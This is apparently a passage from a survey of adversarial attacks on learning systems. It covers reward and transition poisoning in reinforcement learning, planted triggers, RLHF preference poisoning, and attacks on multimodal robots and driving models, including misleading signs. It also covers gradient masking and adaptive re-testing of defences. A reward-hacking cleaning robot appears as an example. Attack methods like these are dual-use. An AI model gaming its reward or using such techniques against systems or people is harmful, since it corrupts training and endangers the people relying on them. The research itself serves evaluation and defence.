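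*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proved how much an attacker must change the rewards to steer two standard learning algorithms, which choose among actions in a single unchanging situation, toward a target action. If the attacker lowers the rewards for the other actions, the total change grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the attacker raises the reward for the target action instead, the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million therefore doubles the total change when lowering rewards, but multiplies it by 10,000 when raising them. In one simulation, the learner chose the worse action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with six without an attack.

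The attacker did not need to know the average rewards, but it saw every choice and could change any reward by any amount. Jun and colleagues note that bounded or discrete rewards, such as whether a user clicks, need a new analysis.

### Poisoning recorded data

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked a learner that estimates rewards and transition probabilities from a fixed set of records, then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. They proved that an attacker free to set the recorded rewards can teach the learner any policy, provided the records contain every action in every state at least once. The attacker only needs to reward the target action slightly in each state and penalise all the others.

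For the attack that keeps individual changes as small as possible, they also proved that

½(1 − γ)Δ ≤ largest single change ≤ ½(1 + γ)Δ.

γ is the discount factor, and Δ is the target action's greatest long-term disadvantage in any state, plus the margin by which the attacker wants it to exceed the alternatives. The two-action example has no later steps, so γ is 0. With Δ = 0.5, both bounds equal 0.25, the even split. With γ = 0.9, the upper bound is 19 times the lower one, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much the attacker must change the rewards.

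In a vehicle simulation with 400 records, changing the rewards by a total L2 norm of 0.73 was enough to move the vehicle's destination. The original rewards had a norm of 112.94. The attacker could choose only policies of a certain linear form, because the vehicle's controller can't learn any others.

The size of the changes to the rewards doesn't measure the harm they do. In another of Ma's examples, the reward in each of two states was 1 for staying in place and 0 for moving. The attack swapped these values, which reversed the best policy. Reward shaping, a legitimate way to speed up learning, also changed every reward by 1, but it lowered all four and left the best policy unchanged. Keeping the norm of an image perturbation small is supposed to ensure that the correct answer stays the same. Reward attacks don't need a norm for this purpose, because the true rewards define the right policy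 however much the attacker falsifies the signal.

### Attacks that react to the learner

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked an agent while it was learning. They are a different group from the one behind the observation attacks described earlier. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term value of each action in each state. The attacker knows the environment and can read the table.

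Zhang and colleagues proved two thresholds for how much an attacker can change a single reward. Below the first, the agent eventually learns the right policy whatever the attacker does. Above the second, the attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in all but a finite number of steps. In the two-action example, both thresholds are 0.2, half the gap between the actions. In a chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of -0.1 and the goal gives 1, they were 0.0069 and 0.132. Attacks also worked at 0.1, so exceeding the second threshold is sufficient but not necessary for an attack to succeed.

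An attack that ignores the learner's progress can be very slow, because it has to wait for the agent to wander into each target state. An adaptive attacker changes the rewards to lead the agent there. It teaches the wrong action first in the target state farthest from the agent's starting point, then in nearer ones. Zhang and colleagues proved that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states in grid-like environments with few target states and a large attack budget. The time for a non-adaptive attack can grow exponentially.

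On the five-state chain, a non-adaptive attack with a budget of 0.2 took about 9,430 steps, and an adaptive attack with a budget of 1 took about 30. Because the budgets differ, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting. When both kinds of attack had a budget of 2, the number of steps still grew exponentially with the length of the chain for the non-adaptive attack, but only linearly for the adaptive one. At a budget of 0.1, adapting brought no advantage.

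### Poisoning the transitions

An attacker can also change which states an agent's actions lead to during training. The previous section described altered dynamics as a test of a finished agent, but here the agent learns from them and may keep the wrong policy after conditions return to normal. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that manages a warehouse's stock. Supply and demand determine the next state, so someone who manipulates them can poison the program's training without changing any rewards.

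Rakhsha and colleagues compared reward poisoning with transition poisoning for agents that maximise their average reward. They assumed that the attacker knows the environment and that every policy eventually visits every state. Under these assumptions, the attacker can always make the target policy the best one by changing rewards, but not always by changing transitions. For instance, if every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies earn the same average reward whatever the transitions are.

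An attacker who can poison transitions can make unwanted actions lead more often to the state with the worst prospects. In a test with four states, this could not make the target policy outperform the alternatives by more than 0.85 per step. Reward poisoning achieved every margin tested, but larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Against an agent that is still learning, both attacks must leave the rewards and transitions of the target actions unchanged. Otherwise the attacker has to keep tampering after the learner has adopted the target policy, as in the last row of the table above.

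Some agents learn a model of the environment and plan with it. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) warns that small errors in this model can accumulate over a long plan. An attacker can cause these errors by corrupting the training data, without access to the model's parameters.

### Do the results hold for neural networks?

The proofs above mostly concern small tables of states, or learners with known guarantees. Neural networks have no such table, and there is much less theory about how they learn. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) therefore tested attacks that require no knowledge of the learning algorithm or of how the environment works.

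The attacker creates a random policy before training starts. In one version of the attack, the attacker reduces the reward by a fixed amount whenever the agent acts much as that policy would. In a maze, this may teach the agent never to take the one correct turn at a crossroads. In an open room, the agent could avoid the penalty by taking another route, so the other version penalises every action that differs from the random policy.

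Xu and colleagues tried both versions on six algorithms and eight simulated tasks, altering between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. In most cases the agents learned much worse policies. Some attacks failed, for example against one algorithm in a moon-landing task. Penalties at random moments usually did little, because they lower the apparent value of both good and bad actions.

These experiments support the prediction that an attacker needs to falsify only a few rewards, since the agent soon avoids the penalised actions. They don't show that tiny changes are enough, because each penalty was larger than the range of average rewards per step. The attacks also could not make the agent learn a policy chosen by the attacker. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) later reported doing so in several environments with limited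 attack budgets.

### When cheap poisoning is impossible

Many learners estimate rewards from features that several actions share, so a false reward for one action also affects the estimates for others. Suppose a vehicle has three speeds and its learner estimates reward as a straight-line function of speed. Nobody can teach it that the middle speed is best, because the highest point of a sloping line is always at one end.

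Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turned this idea into an exact test for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test looks for false rewards of the same linear form that

- leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged, and
- make each target action better than every alternative by some margin ε.

If the largest possible ε is positive, an attacker can impose the target policy with total tampering that becomes negligible relative to the length of training. If it is zero or negative, the tampering required grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard learner with no special defence.

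The team then applied the test to three simulated control tasks, such as making a running robot go backwards, after another program had learned an approximately linear description of each task. When the test predicted success, 97% to 100% of attacks produced the intended behaviour, and when it predicted failure, 88% to 93% failed. These predictions apply only to the learned description. Repeated training on the same task produced some descriptions that were vulnerable and others that were not, so a developer cannot conclude that the task itself is safe.

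### Reward exploitation, reward models and planted triggers

An agent can learn bad behaviour from its rewards without any attacker. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of dirt it collects, it may learn to empty its bin on the floor and start again. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. The robot receives exactly the rewards its designer specified, but the designer specified the wrong thing. To distinguish reward hacking from an attack on the rewards, a tester can compare the rewards the learner received with those the designer's formula should have produced. They differ only if someone has tampered with them. *UNIDOOR* (2025), a paper on planted triggers, instead uses "reward hacking" to mean an attacker replacing the rewards.

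Adversarial inputs to a learned reward model are a different problem because the failure lies in an already trained model. As in the attacks on text-scoring models, the attacker alters an answer until the reward model overrates it. If a training program then uses the inflated score, another agent may learn from a false reward, but the remedy is still a better reward model.

Attackers often use false rewards to plant a hidden trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes agents in simple grid worlds that react to a coloured square never found in the normal environment. Changing the reward function alone was often enough to train such an agent. Measuring the agent's return in the normal environment would expose a policy that poisoning had made generally bad, but it would miss the trigger, because the agent can behave well until the square appears.

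### Who can reach the reward?

Users have the easiest access to an agent's rewards. A recommendation system may treat clicks as rewards, and a chatbot may learn from the mood of users' replies. Zhang and colleagues describe a hostile user who answers a compliment with anger, so that the chatbot learns not to pay compliments. They also cite Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks. Tay shows that groups of users will try to corrupt a learning system, but teaching a chatbot what to say may not be the same as falsifying its reward.

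Most of the proofs let the attacker alter any reward, but users control only their own feedback. Suppose all honest users click on one article and 60% click on another. Hostile accounts that never click on the first and always click on the second must supply about 29% of the feedback to make the second look better. If the honest rates are 61% and 60%, about 1% is enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend designing rewards so that the best action earns much more than the others, though a developer who relies on clicks has little control over the size of that gap.

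When rewards come from sensors, an attacker usually has to tamper with them between the measurement and the learning program. Jun and colleagues point out that large systems often record actions and rewards separately and join them later, which gives an intruder an opportunity to do this. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) assumes such access to a controller in a wireless network. Its attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the controller is doing well. Resisting that attack would be limited evidence of safety, since Xu and colleagues found a similar reward-flipping attack inefficient. An intruder with this much access might also be able to replace the trained policy, which would be simpler.

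Human ratings lie between these cases. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better and train on their choices. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on a fixed collection of such comparisons. A dishonest rater can reverse a choice but cannot set the size of a reward, so it is natural to limit the attacker by the number of comparisons reversed. As with the rarely recorded action in the example, unusual topics are the easiest to attack because there are few honest ratings to outweigh the false ones. Developers can make these attacks harder by having several people rate the same pair of answers, as long as the attacker does not control most of the raters.

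## Systems that take several kinds of input

Many AI systems now combine the kinds of input that earlier sections treated separately. A chatbot may answer a typed question about a video and its soundtrack, and a robot may use camera images to follow a written instruction. An attacker can alter whichever input is easiest to reach, so a change to the soundtrack may cause an error in the chatbot's written answer.

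### How different inputs become comparable

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, divide the computation into three steps:

1. A separate encoder turns each input into vectors: zᵢ = Eᵢ(xᵢ).
2. A fusion step combines the vectors: z = fuse(z₁, …, zₙ).
3. An output network turns the result into an answer: y = g(z).

The encoders have to produce vectors that the later steps can use together. OpenAI's CLIP learned to do this from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training raised the cosine similarity between each picture's vector and that of its own caption, and lowered its similarity to other captions. To label a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cup" and picks the one with the most similar vector.

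The correct object can score only slightly higher than the wrong ones. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) gave CLIP the camera views of a simulated household robot. The object the robot was looking for scored 0.28 to 0.30, and other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25. Changing a score by a few hundredths can therefore make the robot pick the wrong object.

VideoLLaMA2, which writes answers to questions about video and sound, converts sound into vectors of the same length as its language model's word vectors and places them beside the vectors for the video and the question. The language model computes every word of the answer from all of these vectors, so an altered sound can change the answer just as an altered question can. A vision-language-action model outputs a movement instead of a sentence, specifying how far to move the arm, how to turn it, and whether to close the gripper.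 A white-box attacker can follow the gradient from the model's output back to every pixel or sound measurement.

### One input, several inputs, or the match between them

In a joint attack, the attacker may alter every input, each within its own limit:

maximise L(f(x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ), y), with the size of each δᵢ at most εᵢ.

An attack on one input is the special case in which all the other perturbations are zero.

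An attacker can also exploit the assumption that inputs match, for example that two sensors recorded the same moment. Many self-driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack called DejaVu that delayed the LiDAR data by one frame and reduced a 3D detector's mean average precision by 88.5%. If the scanner takes ten frames per second, an object approaching at 20 metres per second appears in the delayed data two metres from its position in the camera image. Every measurement is genuine, so a limit on how far each value may change would not rule out this attack.

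### VLA-Fool: a robot arm in simulation

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, tested all three kinds of attack with a suite called VLA-Fool. They attacked OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters that they had adapted to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The tasks test spatial relations, object recognition, goals and long sequences of steps. A typical instruction is to pick up the orange juice and put it in the basket.

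The table gives the share of attempts that failed.

| Change | Access | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by gradient | White-box | 74% | 80% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| Object's name replaced by "it" or similar | White-box | 50% | 83% | 88% | 75% | 74% |
| Random code after the instruction | Black-box | 69% | 77% | 100% | 83% | 82% |
| Patch on the robot's arm | White-box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
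| Gaussian noise in the image | Black-box | 21% | 87% | 19% | 67% | 48% |
| Random black and white dots | Black-box | 76% | 97% | 83% | 83% | 85% |

These figures overstate the damage by an unknown amount, because the paper gives no failure rate without an attack. Yan and colleagues mention that the robot completed fewer of the non-spatial tasks even when it wasn't attacked, so some of the failures would have happened anyway. The last two rows measure sensitivity to random noise and involve no search for a harmful input.

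Some of the text attacks changed what the robot should have done, for example by replacing "red" with "blue" or "smallest" with "second smallest". A robot that obeys the new instruction fails the original task but has made no mistake. If "the black bowl" becomes "the one", even a person might not know which object to pick up. The arm patch is better evidence of a fault, since it left the instruction and the objects on the table unchanged.

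For the attack on the match, the team maximised the change in similarity between parts of the image and words of the instruction:

average over image parts i and words j of |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, w′ⱼ)|,

where p and w are the original vectors and p′ and w′ the altered ones. This requires access to the model's internal vectors. Failure rates ranged from 90% to 100%. The paper gives a rate for each pairing of two different task categories and none for a category paired with itself, which suggests that the team combined instructions from one category with scenes from another. If so, the robot may have had no way to succeed, for example because the object it was asked to fetch was missing.

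### The CVPR 2026 driving challenge

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about traffic. Each scene had pictures from six cameras and a list of questions, such as whether a collision was likely. The teams could alter all six pictures and add a suffix to each question, but could not change the question itself. They also had the correct answers, which a real attacker might not have.

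In the first phase, the organisers tested entries on DriveLM-Agent, a model known to the teams. Several teams ran a copy on their own computers and used its gradients, which gave them white-box access. In the second phase, the organisers averaged each entry's scores on DriveLM-Agent and a hidden model, Dolphins. Teams could submit at most twice a day and received only a score.

For each question, the score was

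(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99^(characters in the suffix).

A language model judged correctness from 0 to 100. Image similarity was the average cosine similarity between the internal representations of the original and altered images. Each suffix character lowered the score by about 1%, whether or not it did any harm.

| Second-phase entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures and questions | 36.71 |
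| Suffix only (a test by the fifth-placed team) | 37.84 |
| Readable phrases on all six pictures (fifth place) | 60.63 |
| Pixel changes of up to 10/255 (third) | 71.19 |
| Pixel changes of up to 32/255, suffixes of up to six characters (second) | 75.93 |
| Blurred objects and meaningless characters on all six pictures (first) | 76.63 |

The first row shows that the models' answers averaged only about 63 for correctness before any attack. The winning team measured an image similarity of 0.925 in its own tests. If the official figure was close to that, the team's attack reduced correctness to about 17. The published scores are averages over both models, so they don't show how much of this effect transferred to Dolphins.

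The scoring rule gave teams a strong reason to attack the pictures. The winners drew three lines of nine characters on every picture, which, together with the blurring, lowered their score by 7.5%. Adding the same 27 characters to a question would have lowered it by 24%. The low score for suffixes alone is therefore weak evidence that the models resist misleading text. If the suffix was 20 characters long, for example, its score before the penalty would have been about 46.

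Altering two inputs at once can also weaken an attack. The second-placed team initially added "Stop." to the end of questions about motion while adjusting the pictures to produce an answer beginning with "Stationary". The two changes pushed the model towards different first tokens. In the team's local tests, the attack scored 84.23 with all the suffixes, 85.70 with none, and 86.58 with all except the one for motion questions.

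### SoundBreak: wrong answers about a video

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) altered the sound of videos but not the pictures or questions. They had white-box access to VideoLLaMA2 and added the same ten-second sound to every clip, repeating it as needed. This universal perturbation reduced the model's accuracy on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday sounds and scenes, from 95.6% to 3.9%.

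That attack combined six goals, such as making the correct answer less likely and disturbing the model's internal vectors. Most of the effect came from the goal of pushing the audio encoder's output away from its output for the original sound. Used alone, this goal lowered accuracy to 11%. It doesn't require the questions or the correct answers.

The team's attack allowed each measurement to change by between 30% and 100% of the full scale, and the combined perturbation had about four times the energy of the original sound. Successful attacks on speech transcription have used far quieter changes. The team describes some perturbations as perceptually small, based on automatic measures, one of them designed for images, but a listener would probably hear a sound stronger than the original.

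A loud enough sound can also mask the original audio, making questions about it unanswerable. But masking doesn't fully explain the result, because a model guessing among even ten options would be right 10% of the time. The perturbation must also have steered the model away from correct answers. To separate the two effects, a tester can compare the attack with muted sound and with random noise of the same loudness.

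The perturbation worked much less well outside the conditions it was made for. It changed only 13.8% of correct answers about videos of musical performances, compared with 89% for an attack trained on those videos. A weaker version changed 10.3% of correct answers on VideoLLaMA2 and 3.6% to 4.6% on two Qwen models. These results are weak evidence about transfer, since the attack hardly worked on its original target. The team added all the perturbations digitally rather than playing them in a room.

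### Writing in a scene

An attacker can influence many of these systems without gradients by putting words where the camera will see them. CLIP learned from pictures that often contained writing related to their captions, so a visible word can move a picture's vector towards the vector for what the word names. Iranmanesh and Liu cite the SCAM benchmark, in which handwritten labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points, with losses ranging from 3 to 66 points.

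In their own test, they put a sticker with the name of the target object near the household robot's route, closer than the object itself. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes, and in 37 of those it picked up the sticker. The attacker needed no access to the model and did not optimise the sticker's appearance. In some episodes the robot saw the sticker, kept exploring, and returned for it later because its map had stored the false label. Raising the similarity score required for a match would not help, since the sticker and the real object scored in the same range.

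The 68% success rate does not apply to household robots in general. The robot's original detector did not respond to writing, so the researchers added CLIP to represent systems that do. They also used only the 59 of 1,199 episodes in which the robot, when not under attack, could at least find the object, pick it up and carry it to its destination.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording and appearance of signs. They had black-box access but knew the target's task and its standing instructions. Their signs misled a drone-landing system in up to 72.8% of cases, a driving model in 81.8% and an object tracker in 95.5%, and they succeeded in at least 87% of cases on a real robotic vehicle. A sign's appearance affected whether it worked. A driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians when someone held up a sign saying "Proceed", but it went ahead when the same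 word appeared in different colours.

Like a patch, such a sign exceeds any small limit on pixel changes. A limit on area fits better, but it does not distinguish a blank square from the word "Proceed". The sign also does not fit the definition of a meaning-preserving text change, because it leaves the user's instruction unchanged but adds a new statement to the model's input.

The correct response is also harder to define. A robot that takes a bottle for a cup because its label says "cup" is wrong. But a driver should change plans in response to a genuine "Road closed" sign. The driver should also obey a police officer's "Proceed" at an empty junction, but not a stranger's when people are crossing. The tester therefore has to specify who put up the sign, what authority that person has and what else is visible, and then decide what a competent person would do.

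Training a model to resist small pixel changes does not protect it from misleading labels. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to resist pixel perturbations. On photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, these versions were 31.6% accurate, which was lower than standard CLIP. Removing a model's ability to read would stop the attack, but a self-driving car needs that ability to recognize a road-closed sign.

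### No common unit for a pixel, a word and a decibel

To compare attacks on different kinds of input, a tester needs to know when they are equally large, but a change of eight brightness levels, a replaced word and a sound at −30 dB have no common unit.

The simplest solution is to set a separate limit for each input, as in the formula for a joint attack. Each limit keeps its familiar meaning, but the result no longer shows the combined size of the attack. An attacker who may use the full limit on three inputs has more freedom than one who may use it on only one, so a higher success rate for the joint attack is not evidence that the combination itself is dangerous.

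A weighted sum gives a single total, with a price for each kind of change. The driving challenge in effect used one, as taking logarithms of its score shows:

ln(score) = ln(100 − correctness) + ln(image similarity) − 0.01005 × characters.

The scoring weights can determine which attack wins. If the organisers had multiplied the score by 0.999 per character instead of 0.99, a 27-character suffix would have lowered the score by 2.7%, less than the winners lost by altering the pictures.

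Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, avoid choosing prices by hand. They measure each perturbation relative to the size of that input's internal vectors and divide one total among the inputs. For small changes, the loss rises by approximately

λ × sum over inputs m of (share of budget)ₘ × (gradient size)ₘ × (vector size)ₘ,

where λ is the total strength. Suppose that gradient size times vector size is 6 for the image and 2 for the sound, and that λ is 0.1. An even split raises the loss by 0.4, while spending everything on the image raises it by 0.6. Under a fixed total, this approximation always favours attacking the most sensitive input alone. A percentage of an internal vector, however, depends on the model and says nothing about what a person would see or hear. Two models could assign different sizes to the same altered video.

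Testers can also compare changes to different kinds of input by measuring how often people notice them, or how much time, money and access an attacker needs. These measures are closer to the practical risk, but they vary with the setting. People may notice a change to a sign without suspecting an attack, and nobody may be watching a warehouse robot at night. Testers also can't simply add up how noticeable the change to each input is. A slight delay in the sound may go unnoticed in a landscape video but be obvious when someone is speaking. The effort an attack needs can also fall quickly, since a published program can reduce weeks of work to minutes.

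Testers can report the failure rate for every combination of perturbation budgets, including zero for each input. They then do not have to decide how much change in one input is equivalent to a given change in another, and readers can apply their own weights. Five budget levels for each of three inputs require 125 tests, so this method is practical only for a few inputs and levels.

### Does a second input protect the first?

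The idea is plausible because an attacker who alters only the sound of a video leaves the picture intact for the model to use. Results from the driving challenge give it some support. When the fifth-placed team reduced the writing on the side cameras, its score fell from about 59 to 41. The second-placed team lost 15 to 18 points in local tests when it altered only the areas around important objects. Both results suggest that the models could use evidence from the unaltered parts of a scene.

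SoundBreak reports that attacking only the sound cut a model's accuracy to 3.9%, so an intact picture does not always protect a model. The attack also shifted the language model's attention toward the sound. By Hussain and colleagues' measure, average attention to the sound rose from 9.0 to 29.2, while attention to the video fell from 15.5 to 13.3.

A second input can make a system harder or easier to attack, depending on how the system combines the two. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of corrupting each input, independently of the other. A system that fails only when both are corrupted fails 9% of the time, while one that fails when either is corrupted fails 51% of the time, compared with 30% for a single input. Encoding both inputs into a shared representation doesn't guarantee the lower rate. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025)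 reports that the accuracy of LanguageBind, which encodes several kinds of input this way, fell from 80% to 16.2% on thermal images under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The second input must also contain enough information to correct the first. A picture of a closed door cannot show whether a dog is barking behind it. If the inputs overlap, a system can compare them and stop when they disagree, which would make attacks on one input harder. But an attacker may be able to corrupt both. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a car's camera and LiDAR together, and a later study that added radar. Comparing the sensors offers little protection if they all fail to detect the object.

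## What a passed test shows: weak attacks, strong attacks and proofs

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can run the altered input and see the error. If an attack fails, the model may still have a weakness that the search missed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker therefore needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none.

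Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. A certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the output, gives a lower limit. RobustBench lists both figures for one CIFAR-10 network. At 8/255, its accuracy is 32.64% under attack and 32.24% by proof, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test pictures remain undecided. The trade-off is that its accuracy on unaltered pictures is just 44.73%. The top-ranked network is much more accurate under attack, but it has no proof, so a new attack could still lower its score sharply.

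Failed attacks are still evidence of robustness if many capable people have tried. Since 2017, new attacks have taken less than two percentage points off the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured for their PGD-trained network. Few other defences from that period have withstood new attacks as well.

### Gradient masking

A failed attack is most misleading when a defence stops the attack's search from working but leaves the weakness in place. Suppose the developer of the earlier dog-and-cat classifier adds a step that rounds every brightness level to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a level from 100 to 101 now has no effect, because both become 96. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never moves from its starting point, and the classifier looks robust.

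The attacker can do as much damage as before. With a budget of eight levels, the attacker can push about half of the pixel values across a rounding boundary, and each of those changes by 16 levels. The average change is still eight levels, so the score falls from 1.5 to about −0.43 and the answer changes to "cat".

Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues get around it with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the real defence to get the output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but following them over many steps leads to an adversarial example.

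Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten places, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had reached a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The BPDA attack lowered that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that one.

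Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence resizes each picture at random, each gradient applies to only one of the possible sizes. Attackers therefore average gradients over many random draws, as they do for printed patches. This attack reduced one such defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although its developers had dismissed the attack as "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

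- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Any of these signs is a reason to distrust a good result, but their absence proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that many researchers treat the list as a conclusive test, although some defences that mask their gradients show none of the signs.

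### Attacks designed for one defence

To avoid being misled by a weak attack, testers can use an adaptive attack, which they design after studying the defence. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their published results held up.

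By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but the tests were often poor. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all 13 defences they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that could rise without bringing the model closer to an error, so even a perfect search would have failed. The new attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. No single strategy worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

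*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which has the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench, shows that the problem persists. The method adds a step to an already adversarially trained network. Whenever an internal value is close to its average over the training images, the step replaces it with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them.

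Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this step, like rounding, makes the gradient zero over a range of values, so they also tried Square Attack, which uses no gradient, and an adaptive version of PGD that avoids changes the step would erase. The adaptive PGD lowered robust accuracy on a small network by less than half a percentage point. RobustBench later reported a more effective attack, which uses BPDA to replace the zero gradient. The table compares three defences with the networks they were added to.

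| Defence | Original network | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Layer based on differential equations, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each row, the defence seems to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under the best attack. In the last row, some of the successful examples came from the original network, so an attacker did better without the defended network's gradients than with them. The results no longer give evidence that MeanSparse helps. They also don't show that it does harm, even though it scores 0.6 points below the original, because the original has not been tested with an attack tailored to it in the same way.

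Defences for language models have also failed when re-tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences it re-examined, whose developers had reported rates near zero.

Results are more mixed for defences against patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed a defence called SAC, while another, PAD, held up. The paper attributes PAD's success to its use of a large, complex model whose gradients are hard to exploit. Defences that merely mask their gradients resist attacks in the same way, so a better attack may still break PAD.

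### Searching too little

Even without masking, a search can be too weak to find existing failures. For images, the usual cause is too few gradient steps. Athalye and colleagues object to defences that assume a limit on the attacker's computation, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

For text, a narrow list of replacement words has the same effect. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports two attacks on a defended classifier of film reviews. The classifier kept 76.3% of its correct answers under PWWS, which uses WordNet's synonyms, and 84.3% under PSO, which uses another word database, HowNet. A tester who ran only PSO would have overrated the classifier by eight points, though the word lists may not explain the whole gap because the two attacks also search differently.

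In speech recognition, a tester who doesn't simulate room acoustics can conclude that a recogniser is robust when the attack failed only because the adversarial examples were fragile. In reinforcement learning, the attacker may not have trained for long enough, or may have trained only against an older version of the agent, as with the defended Go programs.

A tester can keep increasing the attack's effort until its success rate levels off. This check isn't enough on its own, because the success rate of an attack on the rounding classifier stays at zero from the start. The tester should also remove the limit on perturbation size and confirm that the attack then succeeds every time.

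### Transfer as a test

The number of adversarial examples that transfer from a surrogate depends heavily on how testers make them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 16/255. For most methods the surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The table gives attack success rates for five of the methods.

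| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Vision transformer | Network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.6% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| With gradients from nearby pictures (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| Search for flat regions of the loss (MEF) | 99.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| Random changes to picture and surrogate (OPS) | 99.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

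All five methods fool the surrogate almost every time, so success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of transfer. A tester who used plain gradient steps would conclude that the transformer resists more than 92% of transferred examples, but it resists fewer than 10% of those made with OPS. The better methods avoid perturbations that work only in one exact setting, as training a patch for many camera positions does.

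Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a successful attack. Networks with adversarial training misclassify many ImageNet pictures even when the pictures are unaltered, so part of the 40% in the last column is probably ordinary error.

Several newer methods score below the older VMI-FGSM because their inventors had compared them only with weak alternatives. Transfer is much harder when the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and most targeted methods hardly ever succeeded against defended networks.

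Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a way for companies to estimate the risk from transferred attacks. They consider it infeasible to test every possible surrogate, so they recommend a varied sample. Testers would choose it using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks respond to the same pictures on a scale from 0 to 1. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against each other. A company would use at least three surrogates, including one that scores above about 0.55 against its own model and one that scores below about 0.35, and then apply regression to the results to estimate the overall risk.

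The proposal includes no experiments, and it varies the surrogate more carefully than the attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, changing only the attack raised the success rate on one target from 7.5% to 90.6%. A risk estimate based on a weak attack would be far too low, however well the company chose its surrogates. The type of attack also matters in speech recognition, where resynthesised speech transferred between recognisers but added noise mostly did not.

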